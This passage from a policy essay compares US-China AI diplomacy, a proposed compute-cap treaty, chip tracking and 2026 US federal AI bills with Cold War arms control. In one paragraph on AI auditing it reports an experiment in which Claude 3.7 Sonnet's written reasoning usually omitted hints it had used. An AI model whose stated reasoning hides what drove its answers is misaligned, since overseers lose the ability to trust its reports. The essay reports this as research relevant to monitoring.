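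The American states could start without Rhode Island because they didn't need it. A treaty on AI would achieve little without both the United States and China, so each would have a veto in practice, whatever the assembly's voting rules. The international bodies would also have to be strong enough to overrule the world's two most powerful countries. Baruch could not persuade Stalin to accept such a body, and the coalition's plan leaves open who would take the first risk.

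A third approach is to halt progress towards superintelligence. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, published a draft agreement for the United States and China to lead. It would ban anyone from training a model using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could monitor it.

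Someone hiding a single cluster of 16 H100s could not quickly break the limit of 10^24 operations. An H100 in ordinary use performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach it. But the computation needed for a given level of performance has been falling, by about a factor of three a year on some estimates. At that rate, five years from now the same number of operations would achieve what takes more than 200 times as many today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which inspectors would find much harder to detect than a data centre.

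The draft's inspections are modeled on those in nuclear treaties. Its members could punish violators and, as a last resort, use force against a country that persisted. This comes close to the certain punishment that Baruch demanded. It would work against a small country, but the United States and China could hold each other to the agreement only by threatening a war that both would want to avoid.

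### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments are far from any such treaty, but they resumed talks in 2026. Their first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The two sides held no further dialogue for two years. They agreed to start again after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

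In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calls it AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

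The first agreement on a limit came in November. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar statement in 2024, but only about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

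Like the United Nations resolution of October 1963 on weapons in orbit, this is a political statement about something neither government says it wants to do, and it could lead to a treaty. But a breach would be much harder to detect than a bomb in orbit, because nobody can tell from outside whether a person or a machine ordered an attack.

Bessent also said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, and that China was probably many years behind in chips. That week the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. An American government that believes this has little reason to accept equal limits on AI development. Baruch reasoned similarly about the American atomic monopoly, which lasted four years.

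The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for Chinese safety commitments, and that a grand bargain is neither realistic nor desirable. US senators disagree about whether to talk to China at all. In Semafor, Republican James Lankford supported a dialogue because the two countries lead in innovation, while Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that China could be trusted. On the Chinese side, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

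In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI, made up of 40 experts, and an annual dialogue on AI between governments. Neither can make binding rules. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

### Where AI differs from the four cases

Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the bombs and rockets of the Cold War. In 1946 the United States could offer to hand over its atomic plants because it owned them. A president who wanted to make a similar offer for AI would first need power over privately owned companies. Unlike the space companies of 1966, AI companies are already among the most valuable in the world, and they lobby the governments that would negotiate on their behalf.

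The four historical cases also had clear dates. Everyone knew when the bomb had fallen on Hiroshima and when Sputnik was in orbit. AI has improved in many steps, and people may argue for years about whether the dangerous power has arrived. The closest comparison is West Germany's army, which grew gradually from a hundred volunteers, but the government planned that growth and parliament knew about it in advance. Hall wants a company's constitution to name the levels of capability at which the company must seek outside approval. Such thresholds would make it clearer when that power has arrived, though someone would still have to measure capability honestly.

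Outsiders' ability to monitor AI depends largely on chips. Advanced chips are easier to control than uranium because few factories can make the best ones, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But chips are small, and a customer can rent them from another continent. In December 2026, members of Congress were questioning Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged Huang's earlier statement that he had counted every chip Nvidia sent to Megaspeed. If the seller's count is in dispute, treaty inspectors could not rely on company records.

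Giving up AI also looks like a larger sacrifice than giving up most weapons, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear precedent for a sacrifice of this kind. Because AI has civilian uses, a country that stopped developing it would lose economic growth as well as military strength. Narrow limits would require giving up much less. For example, a rule that several people must authorise an attack would barely affect a hospital or a software company.

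The most hopeful difference is that AI might help enforce limits on itself. Forethought points out that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, since they write out much of their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can search. But the reasoning isn't always reliable. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. Records of what a system did, such as which files it opened, are better evidence than its explanations.

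AI inspectors could also reveal less than the foreign inspectors Stalin feared. An AI system could in theory examine a secret site, report only whether the site complied with the treaty, and then erase everything else it learned. Both countries would have to trust the system before it could help them trust each other, and neither has a record of trusting such a system.

### The case against early rules

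Early rules can be wrong in ways that later drafts correct. In *Congress Should Do Something* (July 2026), Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. Its central part was introduced as the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft was published, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as fast for Congress on any subject. That version also set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

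By December the revised FRONTIER Act no longer overrode stronger state laws. If the bill had passed quickly in the summer, it might have removed existing checks, so the delay helped, as it had with West Germany's emergency laws. The drawback was that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the original bill, had not joined the new version, though he was still talking to Trahan.

Leading AI companies may shape early rules in their own favour. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim feared even more that a weak law would satisfy Congress and prevent a stronger one. Companies that would probably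 benefit from a modest bill are poor judges of one argument they could make for it, that passing a modest law is better than failing to pass a strict one.

Strict rules can also favour the same companies, because a licensing system costs a large developer little compared with its revenue but may keep a small one out altogether. OpenAI publicly called for licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The original FRONTIER Act set lighter requirements for smaller developers to reduce this problem.

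The most serious objection is that a check on AI companies could give the government the power that people want to limit. Under the MONITOR Act, nobody could release an advanced model without approval. A president with an obedient regulator might refuse approval to a critic's company and grant it to a friend's. Forethought reports that a recent executive order already gives parts of the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Anyone who took control of an international body that held the majority of advanced chips would have even more power.

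Congress could reduce the danger at home by dividing power over AI, as the American founders did with their new government. For instance, it could let courts review a decision to block a model, or let an inspector independent of the president see the regulator's files. Early rules without such protections may be worse than having no rules.

### Whether the window is open

Politicians were willing to regulate AI in 2023, then lost interest, and became willing again in 2026. CSIS describes the first period, when governments held a summit on AI safety and the European Union rushed to add rules for generative models to its AI Act. Later the US government opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, and international meetings turned to investment and adoption. Politicians lost interest in regulation because they had begun to worry more about falling behind than about the risks, not because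 someone had won the AI race.

The change back began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in hacking and cyber defence. Bullock writes that Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security, then made remarkable changes in what they said and did. This fits Amodei's view that visible danger creates a chance to act more closely than it fits the fear that the chance is gone once the danger is visible. But no company or country was yet strong enough to refuse a law, so the episode can't show what would happen if one were.

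Trump's position moved back and forth in the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early October his administration announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). In November Trump told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, he opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent announced the agreement on military decisions the next day.

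Congress has been more consistent in its statements but slow to act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. That month, Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch" and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but senators said that nothing was advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

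Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will lapse. Before the November elections, some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the last weeks of the session to push through their own bill, much as Germany's outgoing parliament used its final weeks in 2025 to loosen the limit on government borrowing. Democrats will control the new Congress, so a strong bill is more likely to reach Trump, though he could veto it.

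In the meantime, the main federal controls on frontier AI come from the president. The Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and according to Hashim and colleagues, the administration currently approves new models informally before release. The president could introduce these measures much faster than Congress could have passed a law, but a president can also withdraw them just as quickly.
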